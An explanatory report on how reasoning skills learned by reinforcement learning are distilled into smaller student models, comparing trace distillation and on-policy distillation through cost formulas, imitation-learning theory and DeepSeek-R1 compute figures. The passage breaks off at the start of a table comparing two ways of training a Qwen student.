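# Distillation of reinforcement-learned reasoning and the cost of long-horizon training

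## Reasoning models, distillation and the cost in question

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often totaling thousands of tokens, before answering. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which anyone can download. Both companies used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and training makes it more likely to do what worked.

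RL of this kind is expensive, but once a developer has trained one model this way, it can train other models on that model's written reasoning, which costs far less. Developers call this distillation. The model that supplies the behaviour is the teacher, and the one that copies it is the student. How far distillation makes RL a one-off expense depends on how both procedures work and on what counts as another model.

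### Reinforcement learning, step by step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a useful example because it includes training settings that leading labs usually keep private. It describes how DeepSeek trained a model named R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no later training for reasoning or chat, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. A single training step went as follows.

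1. Draw 32 questions from mathematics, programming, science and logic, all with answers that a program can check.
2. Have the model write 16 separate attempts at each question, 512 in total. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens, and raised the cap to 65,536 after step 8,200.
3. Score each finished attempt. For mathematics a program compares the final answer with the reference answer, and for code it runs the solution against test cases. An equally weighted second reward covers format, chiefly whether the reasoning sits inside the designated tags.
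4. Compare each attempt with the other 15 at the same question.
5. Adjust the model so that the better attempts become more probable and the worse ones less, then go back to the start.

The comparison in step 4 uses a quantity called the advantage. If the 16 attempts at a question earn rewards $r_1$ to $r_{16}$, then attempt $i$ gets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

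Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right (reward 1) and the rest are wrong (reward 0), ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, whether or not it helped. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the 16 long texts it generated.

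R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew steadily longer during training because longer reasoning earned more reward. The method therefore needs more compute per attempt as the model improves.

### Why long episodes are expensive

An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or last action. Part of the compute in RL goes to generating episodes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the next token of existing example texts, but in RL the model has to write the examples itself, token by token, and each update makes the old ones out of date. At the higher cap, one R1-Zero step could involve generating up to 33.6 million tokens.

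*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which this writing takes roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time in a training step. In the paper's own smaller test, the share was 49%, rising to 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. The longest attempts also waste machine time, because machines that finish early sit idle until the last one is done. For a strong model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), one round of writing typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *SortedRL* (2026).

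Reinforcement learning is also expensive because the model learns so little from each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) measures this in bits of information. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, while each token of ordinary training text provides perhaps three bits late in training. A 10,000-token attempt that ends in a verdict therefore yields at most one ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For the hardest software tasks of 2025, where an attempt might run to a million tokens, the maximum is a millionth of a bit per token.

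A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, which it reaches when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it carries about 0.47 bits, and at 99% about 0.08, so polishing a skill the model nearly has also yields little information per verdict. By this bound, R1-Zero's 5.3 million verdicts together carried at most two-thirds of a megabyte.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and according to the essay, real learning may fall short of them in either kind of training. A scoring rule with partial credit would raise the limit for RL. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a proof works helps a would-be mathematician more than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. R1-Zero clearly learned a lot from its two-thirds of a megabyte. I think the argument explains well why RL needs so many attempts, but it is a poor guide to the number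 required.

A reward given only at the end of an attempt also doesn't show which of its thousands of tokens led to the result. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) lists this as a weakness of RL on long reasoning, along with training steps that get slower as the permitted length grows. PPO, an older RL algorithm, addresses it by training a second network to predict the outcome from a partial attempt. DeepSeek dropped that network. It is usually about as large as the model itself, and a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial attempt is weak evidence about the result.

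Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code runner or a browser, bring further costs because, as Gholipour and colleagues note, they have to reprocess a growing record of the task at every turn and wait for their tools to respond. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. RL can also fail to start because, as Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, a model gets no learning signal until its first correct attempt.

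Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), uses a broader term for the same difficulty, effective horizon length. She defines it, in a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, as the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model helps or hurts. She measures it in "subjective seconds", roughly seconds of human-equivalent thought, and in her forecast the compute needed for training rises in proportion to it. Sparse or noisy feedback lengthens it, as do actions whose consequences take a long time to appear. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model. Effective horizon length can be much shorter than the episode. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system played strongly with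 a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra lists imitating the recorded behaviour of experts as one way to shorten the horizon, and distillation does this with another model as the expert.

### Trace distillation

A reasoning trace records the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer or, for an agent, its reasoning and actions. Trace distillation is supervised fine-tuning of a student model on traces that a teacher model wrote. *OpenThoughts* (2025), an open recipe for building such datasets, has separate stages for sourcing questions, filtering questions, sampling from the teacher and filtering answers.

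1. Collect questions, mostly ones with known answers.
2. Have the teacher write several attempts at each. DeepSeek used an intermediate version of R1 as the teacher.
3. Keep only the attempts that reach the right answer. Where no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek had another of its models judge it against the reference. It also threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.
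4. Fine-tune the student on what remains.

This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 others on tasks like writing and translation. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, so the whole set is roughly 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained six student models on it, making two or three passes through the data for each. The students were Qwen and Llama models, developed by other companies, and had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, compared with the teacher's 671 billion.

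For a question $x$ and a teacher's trace $y$, the student $\pi_\theta$ minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the ordinary loss for predicting text. The student gets a correction at every token and writes nothing itself during training. It needs no access to the teacher either, only to the text, which is why traces can cross from one company's model family to another's. The weakness is that the student practises only on situations the teacher got into. When it later makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, nothing in its training covers what to do next, and over a long episode such errors can build up.

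### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student generates the text and the teacher grades it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and being told only who won. Trace distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach. OPD is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

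The procedure borrows most of its machinery from RL. The student writes an attempt. The teacher then reads it and reports, for every token, how probable it would have found that token at that point. The training loss is the reverse KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), added up over the student's text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

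$\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means the student wrote the text. Each token's reward is the bracketed term with its sign flipped. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the reward is ln(0.1), or −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is +0.4. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the per-token terms add up exactly to the divergence over whole texts, so scoring token by token is exact. Scoring only the tokens the student wrote, as above, is the most common variant and takes the least computation.

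In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student, a 4-billion-parameter model, is asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalizes the words that begin the wrong line of thought. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from everything before it. With RL, the only feedback would have been that the attempt failed.

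OPD also makes generation less expensive. Training can use partial attempts, because the reward doesn't depend on how they end. The smaller model does the slow work of generating text, and the teacher only evaluates it. However, a penalty on a token does not identify a better one (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*), so OPD does little to promote a good alternative that the student almost never samples. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tunes the student on traces first and runs OPD afterwards. OPD also requires access to the teacher and its token probabilities for every student.

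| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback | Cost of one more student |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | The model being trained | One verdict per attempt | A full new set of attempts |
| Trace distillation | The teacher | Every token | Fine-tuning on existing traces |
| OPD | The student | Every token | New student text, which the teacher must score |

### The cost as a formula

Suppose a developer wants $N$ models with some reasoning skill, and that giving one of them the skill by RL costs $C_{RL}$. Without distillation the bill is

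$$N \times C_{RL}$$

With distillation it is

$$C_{teacher} + C_{traces} + N \times c_{student}$$

where $C_{teacher}$ is the cost of the teacher's RL run, $C_{traces}$ the cost of having the teacher write the traces and filtering them, and $c_{student}$ the cost of training one student. Accountants call this amortization, the spreading of a cost paid once over everything that benefits from it. The average cost per student is $(C_{teacher} + C_{traces})/N + c_{student}$, which falls towards $c_{student}$ as $N$ grows.

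In a hypothetical case, an RL run costs 100 units, a set of traces 5 and training each student 1. One student costs 106 by distillation, including the teacher's RL run, against 100 by RL alone, though the developer then has the teacher as well. Two students cost 107 against 200, and ten cost 115 against 1,000. The saving depends far more on how many students share the teacher than on the exact price of the traces.

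The formula gives a fair comparison only if both routes reach the same quality. Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the cost of reaching a target quality, so distilling a student cheaply saves nothing if it never reaches the target. $C_{RL}$ also depends on the model. Generating attempts costs less with a small model than with a large one, so using the teacher's RL cost for each small student exaggerates the saving. However, a weak model may never get a first success in RL, and then it can't learn the skill that way at any cost.

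OPD moves the teacher's work from the shared cost to $c_{student}$. Traces are a shared cost because they can be reused. DeepSeek trained its six students on the same set, which it had already used for a fine-tuning stage of R1. In OPD, the teacher scores each student's own text, and those scores can't be reused for the next student.

### What counts as another model

Most of the disagreement one could have about these formulas is really about $N$, which can stand for four different things.

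When the cost is counted per smaller copy, $N$ is the number of cheaper versions made from a model that already exists, like DeepSeek's six. Amortization is most likely to work here, because the teacher is stronger than its students and they only need to learn what it can already do. The students' quality remains an open question. Song and Zheng report that a much stronger teacher can produce a worse student than a moderate one, because the student lacks the capacity or the training budget to follow it.

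When counted per domain, $N$ is the number of fields of skill, such as mathematics, programming or office work with tools. R1 had extensive RL in mathematics and competitive programming but little in software engineering, and DeepSeek reports no huge improvement over its earlier model on software engineering benchmarks. If skills learned through RL don't transfer between domains, every domain needs its own $C_{teacher}$. A developer can still combine specialist teachers in one student. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a multi-teacher form of OPD that sends each question to a teacher for its domain. This spreads the cost of the specialists over later students, but each specialist still needs its own RL run.

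**Per new base model.** Developers replace their base models regularly, and $N$ can be the number of replacements. Old traces remain readable because they are text. OPD is more awkward because two model families may tokenize text differently, a problem that *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) addresses. A harder question is whether a better base model that learns from an old teacher ends up as good as it would have been after its own RL run. If it does, one run can serve several generations of base models. If it ends up only about as good as the old teacher, the developer will want to pay for RL again.

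**Per advance of the frontier.** Here $N$ counts improvements on the best existing model, so there is no stronger teacher to copy. Someone has to find the new skill, by RL or another method, before anyone can distil it. Distillation may still lower the cost, because a developer can use traces from the last model to give the next RL run a better start. DeepSeek did this on a small scale with R1. It took traces from R1-Zero, had people and a language model rewrite them in a more readable style, fine-tuned the base model on the result and then ran RL again. In the formula, each advance adds a new $C_{teacher}$, which is the cost of a run from scratch minus whatever the head start saved.

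## Theory: why copying a trained model is cheaper than rediscovering its skill

Distillation only saves money if training one student ($c_{student}$ in the cost formula) is far cheaper than giving that student its own RL run. In theory it should be, because a teacher's trace holds much more information than a verdict on whether an attempt succeeded, and it contains a success that RL would have had to find by chance. However, an old result from research on robots and game-playing programs shows that copying an expert can get rapidly worse as the task gets longer. Much of the recent theory is about when that result applies to language models.

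### One verdict against 10,000 tokens

A token in a teacher's trace gives the student $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, where $p$ is the probability the student assigned to that token. At the Oxford Martin essay's figure of three bits per token, a 10,000-token trace provides 30,000 bits, while a pass/fail reward in RL provides at most one bit, however long the attempt.

That figure makes distillation look better than it is. A student that already writes passable mathematics can predict most of the trace. Suppose it gives 9,000 of the tokens a probability of 99% and the other 1,000 a probability of 25%. The trace then carries about 2,100 bits, nearly all from the 1,000 uncertain tokens. Some of those bits come only from the teacher's own randomness. If the teacher also gave each of the uncertain tokens a probability of 25%, the student has nothing to learn from them.

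The tokens are redundant too. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that longer recordings of an expert need not reduce the learner's error, because the steps within one recording depend on each other. Ten thousand tokens about one integral therefore don't count as ten thousand independent examples. Some of the remaining information is style, and Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's manner and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

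The 30,000-bit estimate therefore needs a large reduction. If only 50 tokens in the trace mark real choices between lines of reasoning, and the student gets two bits from each, it gets 100 bits in total. That is one 300th of the estimate, but still 100 times the most a verdict can carry. Nobody knows the true ratio, which must vary with the student and the task.

### Paying for the search

When a model succeeds on only 0.1% of attempts, each correct-or-incorrect verdict provides about 0.011 bits of information on average, and RL becomes a search for rare successes. With 16 attempts per question, as in R1-Zero's training, about 98% of such questions produce no success and therefore no signal about correctness. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes an average of 10 million tokens per success, while a teacher that solves half of these problems writes 20,000.

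Supervised training skips the search because, as Cetin and colleagues note, its loss always contains the correct response. Finding that response the first time still requires a search, which is part of $C_{teacher}$.

Cetin and colleagues also tried removing the search from the teacher's training. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model each problem together with its solution, and trained it by RL to write explanations. Its reward rose when reading the explanation increased the probability a small student model assigned to the correct solution, and fell when the explanation made leaps that were improbable under the student model. This reward ranks explanations from the first training step, before the teacher is any good. After 125 steps, they used the teacher's explanations of about 17,000 problems to train a 32-billion-parameter student, which scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME. A student trained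 on cleaned-up traces from far larger reasoning models scored 63.3%.

The AIME that year had 30 problems, so the two students are one problem apart. The small teacher had also been briefly fine-tuned on an existing reasoning dataset. Still, such close scores are impressive given the difference in teacher size, and they suggest that search accounts for much of a strong teacher's cost. The method needs a known solution for every problem, so it can't help with problems that no model or person has solved yet.

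### How errors compound

Imitation learning trains machines to copy an expert's decisions, and its supervised version is called behaviour cloning. Trace distillation is behaviour cloning in which the decisions are tokens. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning's performance guarantee worsens with the square of the task's length.

The derivation is short. Take a task of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the student departs from the expert at step $t$, measured in situations the expert gets into, and let $\epsilon$ be the average over all steps. Until its first departure the student is on the expert's path, so the chance that the first departure comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that the student is somewhere its training never covered. In the worst case it pays the full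 cost for all of the remaining steps, so

$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to slip and the other counts the length of the aftermath.

The worst case can happen, as in an example by Kääriäinen cited in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). A model predicts each output from the previous one, so an error makes later outputs wrong until another error cancels it. With a 0.1% error rate on correct inputs, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 5 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000, roughly sixty times as many for ten times the length.

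Reasoning tasks usually give a single reward at the end, so a slip can lose at most that reward, and the student's expected loss grows at most linearly with $T$. Long episodes are still hard. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step and cannot recover from any slip. Then $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, of 1,000-step episodes contain no slip, but only about 0.005% of 10,000-step episodes do. Reaching 37% at the longer length requires a slip rate of 0.01%. Repairing nine slips out of ten would have the same effect, and reasoning models do often revise what they have written.

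Repair is the idea behind DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed. It goes in rounds:

1. Train the student on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the student attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the dataset, retrain on everything and go back to step 2.

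The student now practises on its own mistakes, which changes the bound. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine an episode in which the student plays the first $t$ steps and the expert plays the rest, and raise $t$ by one at a time. Each increase costs at most $u$ times the chance that the student departs from the expert at that step. Added up over the episode, that gives

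$$\text{extra cost} \le u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the student's error rate in situations the student itself reaches. For 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and $u = 5$, the bound is 5, compared with 1,000 for behaviour cloning. If one mistake can ruin everything, $u$ is as large as $T$ and DAgger's guarantee is no better. It also keeps the expert on call, and the number of rounds it needs grows almost in proportion to the length of the task. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, is its descendant.

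### When length doesn't matter

The $T^2$ bound takes the slip rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead analyzed the slip rate after a student has trained on $n$ traces, and reached a very different conclusion.

They analysed the ordinary trace distillation loss. Minimising it amounts to finding the student under which the $n$ complete traces are most probable. What improves with more traces is therefore the student's match to whole traces, and with it the chance of getting through an entire episode without a departure. For a deterministic teacher, which always takes the same step in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

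$$\text{gap to teacher} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the range of the total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies (ways of behaving) that the student could learn. The episode length $T$ does not appear. With a pass/fail reward ($R=1$), a million possible policies and $\delta$ = 5%, 1,400 traces keep the gap to 10 percentage points, whether episodes last 100 steps or 100,000. A real network could learn far more than a million policies, so the figure of 1,400 means little in practice, but the lack of dependence on length is striking.

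This is consistent with the slip arithmetic, where the rate stayed at 0.1% as the episodes grew. If a student has enough traces to keep its chance of any departure in an episode at 10%, its slip rate is about 0.01% per step over 1,000 steps and 0.001% per step over 10,000. Longer traces contain more steps to learn from, and the slip rate falls to match. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their conditions, no method with a live expert can improve on this guarantee in every case.

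How far language-model students meet those conditions depends mostly on their size.

| Condition | Student with the teacher's architecture | Much smaller student |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed range | Yes, with pass/fail scoring | Yes, with pass/fail scoring |
| The same weights act at every step | Yes | Yes |
| The student could represent the teacher exactly | Yes | Doubtful |
| The teacher is deterministic | No, it samples its tokens | No, it samples its tokens |
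| Training finds nearly the best fit to whole traces | Harder as traces lengthen | Harder as traces lengthen |

If the teacher samples its tokens, the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many traces instead of twice as many, but the bound still does not depend on trace length. Imperfect training is a subtler problem. The theorem allows some excess loss, but the excess is summed over the whole trace, so 0.00001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 10,000 tokens.

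The important condition is that the student can represent the teacher, which smaller students probably can't. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this condition fails, and gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker model as an example. Suppose the best possible student differs from the teacher by $\epsilon^2$, measured over whole traces. Ordinary next-token training may then produce a student that differs by $\epsilon^2 T$, where $T$ is the trace length in tokens. At $\epsilon^2 = 0.0001$, this is 0.1 for 1,000 tokens and 1 for 10,000, where the guarantee is meaningless. More traces don't help, because the error comes from the student's limits.

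They also proved that every training objective that sums per-token losses has this worst case, including those that use a live expert. A better estimator exists, but it is impractical to run, and they showed that no efficient algorithm can do much better for one simple class of models, under a standard cryptographic assumption. All of these results are worst cases, and they don't apply to a student that is close to its teacher in a stricter sense.

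Longer tasks may be harder to learn even for a student with the teacher's architecture. Foster and colleagues tested their result by training copies of expert networks at different episode lengths. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with 50 to 500 steps, the gap between copy and expert did not grow with length. It did grow on a language task, where a small transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex expert, and they found that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity rose with length. Walking for 500 steps, by contrast, takes the same skill as walking for 50. A week-long software project is surely more like the brackets, because it needs planning that a ten-minute fix doesn't, so the finding that length doesn't matter is less reassuring for developers than it first appears.

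### What a live teacher adds

Developers find that on-policy distillation often beats trace distillation even when the student has its teacher's architecture, although the theorem implies it should have little to offer in that case. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, explain this by noise in the teacher. In their model, the teacher follows a good policy but at each step has a probability $\eta$ of acting on noise. The student's goal is to match the good policy without the noise.

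In the worst case, the number of recorded traces a student needs grows as $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate per step and $T$ is the number of steps. Noise of 0.1% multiplies the requirement by 2.7 at 1,000 steps and by about 22,000 at 10,000. These factors are the reciprocals of the 37% and 0.005% in the slip example, because only that share of traces stays on the clean path to the end. If the teacher labels situations that the student reaches, the requirement grows only with $T^2$. The requirement does not depend on length if the clean policy is deterministic and the noise is mild and spread over many possible tokens.

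The exponential penalty applies to a student that must do better than the teacher it learns from. Matching the noisy teacher carries no penalty for task length, because Foster and colleagues' theorem covers stochastic teachers. A teacher with fatal slips at 0.1% of steps would finish only 0.005% of 10,000-step tasks, so no developer would choose it. The exponential penalty matters most for teachers that are mediocre at long tasks, which may well describe most teachers at the edge of what models can do.

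Sriraman and colleagues' experiment supports both halves of the theory. They trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the steps. With a clean teacher, trace distillation learned fastest. They then used a teacher that had a 20% chance of erring at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first error. Trace distillation learned nothing from this teacher, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries. Their variant of on-policy distillation, in which the student always picks its most probable token when writing its attempts, reached perfect accuracy. The guarantee therefore applies to that variant and doesn't automatically extend to the on-policy distillation that developers use.

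Standard on-policy distillation also brings back a milder version of the exploration problem. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, worked out how hard each training objective pushes on each token. Under the usual reverse KL, the push is proportional to the student's probability for the token. If the teacher gives a token 90% probability and the student gives it one in a million, the push is roughly 0.000016 by their formula. Under forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, it is 0.9. In their test on programming interfaces published after the student model's release, reverse KL struggled to pass on the teacher's knowledge and forward KL succeeded. The usual form of on-policy distillation therefore teaches skills the student already partly has efficiently, but new ones slowly.

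A weak student faces another difficulty because its own attempts supply the training data. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* how updates that improve agreement with the teacher at one point in a text can push the student towards continuations it can't handle. Its next attempts are then worse, so the teacher has less useful text to give feedback on. Training the student on traces first prevents much of this, even when that training alone barely raises its accuracy.

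They also found that a 1.5-billion-parameter student gained a lot from a teacher of its own size that had gone through more RL, but little from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with higher benchmark scores. The next larger student showed the same pattern. Two pairs of teachers are limited evidence, but if the pattern holds widely, an RL run would be harder to amortize across student sizes, because the best teacher for each size would be a model of that size with its own RL run.

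A student's gains can also depend on how many tries it gets. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured eight student-teacher pairs before and after on-policy distillation. Accuracy on a single try rose in all eight, but the chance of at least one success in many tries (up to 1,024) fell in three, all in mathematics. One 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 7.8 points on the 2024 AIME with one try and lost 16.7 points with 1,024. They proved that this can happen even when the teacher is better on every problem, because training may raise the student's success rate on problems it often solves while lowering it on those it rarely solves. This matters to developers who plan to continue with RL, which learns from rare successes.

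### What experiments should find

If the theory describes real training, a student with its teacher's architecture should get close to the teacher's performance with much less compute than RL needs, and longer episodes should not by themselves raise the number of traces required. Halving the remaining gap should take roughly four times as many traces. A much smaller student should fall further behind on longer tasks, and at some point extra traces should stop helping it.

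On-policy distillation should have its largest advantage when teachers are noisy and episodes are long, and only a small advantage when a reliable teacher trains a student of its own size. It should do badly with students too weak to produce sensible attempts, unless they train on traces first. The theory is less clear about small students. Learning from their own mistakes ought to help them, but the worst case that Rohatgi and colleagues found also applies to a live teacher.

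The guarantees here all work by bringing the student close to the teacher's behaviour. At best, they show that the student can filter out the noise of an erratic teacher, and none shows that it will surpass a reliable one. If plain trace distillation regularly produced students that did much better than their teachers on new problems, the theory would be missing something important.

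## Compute records: what the teacher, the traces and each student cost

In theory, training one more student should take far less compute than another RL run. A few developers have published figures that show how much less, mostly in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for an hour). DeepSeek reported figures for its teacher and its traces, Alibaba's Qwen team for two ways of improving the same student, and researchers at Thinking Machines and Nvidia for on-policy distillation on models that anyone can download. None of them published every term of the cost formula, so a full comparison has to combine figures from different companies.

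### The cost of R1

DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *DeepSeek-R1* converts the GPU-hours to dollars at a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The R1-Zero run occupied 512 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 then took the same chips for about 80.

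The 5,000 GPU-hours in the middle row were used to create the 800,000 examples that R1 and all six students shared. $C_{traces}$ was therefore 5,000 GPU-hours, regardless of the number of students. The figure seems to include the few thousand rewritten R1-Zero traces used at the start of R1's training, so the 800,000 examples probably took slightly less.

Producing the students also didn't require all the other compute in the table. Their reasoning traces came from R1 as it was after its first RL stage, when it scored 74.0% on the 2024 AIME. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, after more fine-tuning and another 1,700 steps of RL. R1-Zero's steps took about 68 seconds each. At that pace, the last 1,700 steps would have used about 17,000 GPU-hours, leaving roughly 130,000 for the students' teacher and its traces.

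The table also offers a rare measure of how much compute R1 saved by starting from R1-Zero's traces. R1's training took 41,000 GPU-hours, about 60% less than R1-Zero's 101,000. R1 ended up far better at programming (a rating of 2,029 against 1,444 on the competition site Codeforces) and slightly better on the AIME, though worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. However, R1-Zero already had most of R1's mathematical skill, so the 60% is the saving on re-learning a known skill with improvements. A run that aims well beyond its predecessor might save much less.

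### Costs outside the total

Pretraining is the largest missing item. DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens before any RL began, and the six students started from models that Alibaba and Meta had already pretrained. Leaving pretraining out doesn't distort the comparison between RL and distillation, because both start from a pretrained model.

The cost of experiments matters more. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and says the results gave it the confidence to scale up. It gives no price for that work. The table also leaves out any failed or repeated runs, the training of the models that scored helpfulness and safety, and the pay of the people who rewrote and checked traces. All of these belong in $C_{teacher}$. A developer that distils from R1 doesn't have to repeat them, so it saves more than the table implies, but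 the teacher's cost to be recovered through the students is also larger.

Some of the teacher's skill may have come from training that other companies paid for. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned indirectly from those models.

The table also omits the students' own training, which has to be estimated.

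### Attempts and traces

R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, 6.6 times the number of examples in the fine-tuning set. If its attempts averaged the same length as those examples, about 5,400 tokens, it generated 29 billion tokens, compared with 4.3 billion in the set. The difference in cost might suggest a larger gap.

The R1-Zero attempts and the distillation traces also differ little in cost. The R1-Zero run works out to 68 GPU-seconds per attempt, or about four cents, including the scoring and the model updates. The traces took about 30 GPU-seconds for each reasoning example that DeepSeek kept, including the attempts it discarded.

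Reuse makes the bigger difference. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on each attempt only once, but it trained seven models (R1 and its six students) on the fine-tuning set, with two or three passes each. That comes to around 14 million readings of 800,000 texts, and each new student would add more.

### Training one student

A standard approximation puts the compute for training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for reading the token and four for working out the corrections. Estimating a student's cost takes three further assumptions:

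1. The student reads 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.31 billion tokens, 2.5 times over.
2. An H800 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak.
3. Training achieves 35% of that peak, or $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second.

For the 32-billion-parameter student this gives

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (10.8 \times 10^9) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

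which takes about 1,640 GPU-hours, or $3,300 at DeepSeek's rental price. The table repeats the calculation for all six students and adds their scores on the 2024 AIME. The scores come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), in which the Qwen team tested most of R1's students against its own models, except for the 7-billion-parameter student's, which Thinking Machines cites.

| Student | Estimated GPU-hours | AIME 2024 |
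|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 80 | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 360 | 55.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 410 | 50.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 720 | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 1,640 | 72.6% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 3,590 | 70.0% |

Training all six students takes about 6,800 GPU-hours, less than 5% of R1's total. This estimate is probably low. Thinking Machines counts $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations for training an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 traces, almost four times as much per trace as the formula gives for one pass over DeepSeek's traces. Longer traces or repeated passes could explain the difference. Even if every figure in the table is four times too low, the six students take 27,000 GPU-hours, under a fifth of R1's total.

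The 32-billion-parameter student scored within two points of its teacher checkpoint, for about 1% of the cost of R1. The smallest student cost almost nothing to train but scored 45 points below the teacher, which matches the theory that students with much less capacity fall short however cheap their training is. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student cost over twice as much as the largest Qwen student and scored lower, so size isn't the only factor.

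### Two ways to improve the same student

R1's students show how much compute trace distillation takes, but not how much RL would have taken on the same models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* has the most useful direct comparison. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from larger models' traces and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions.

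| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace distillation | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | Not reported |
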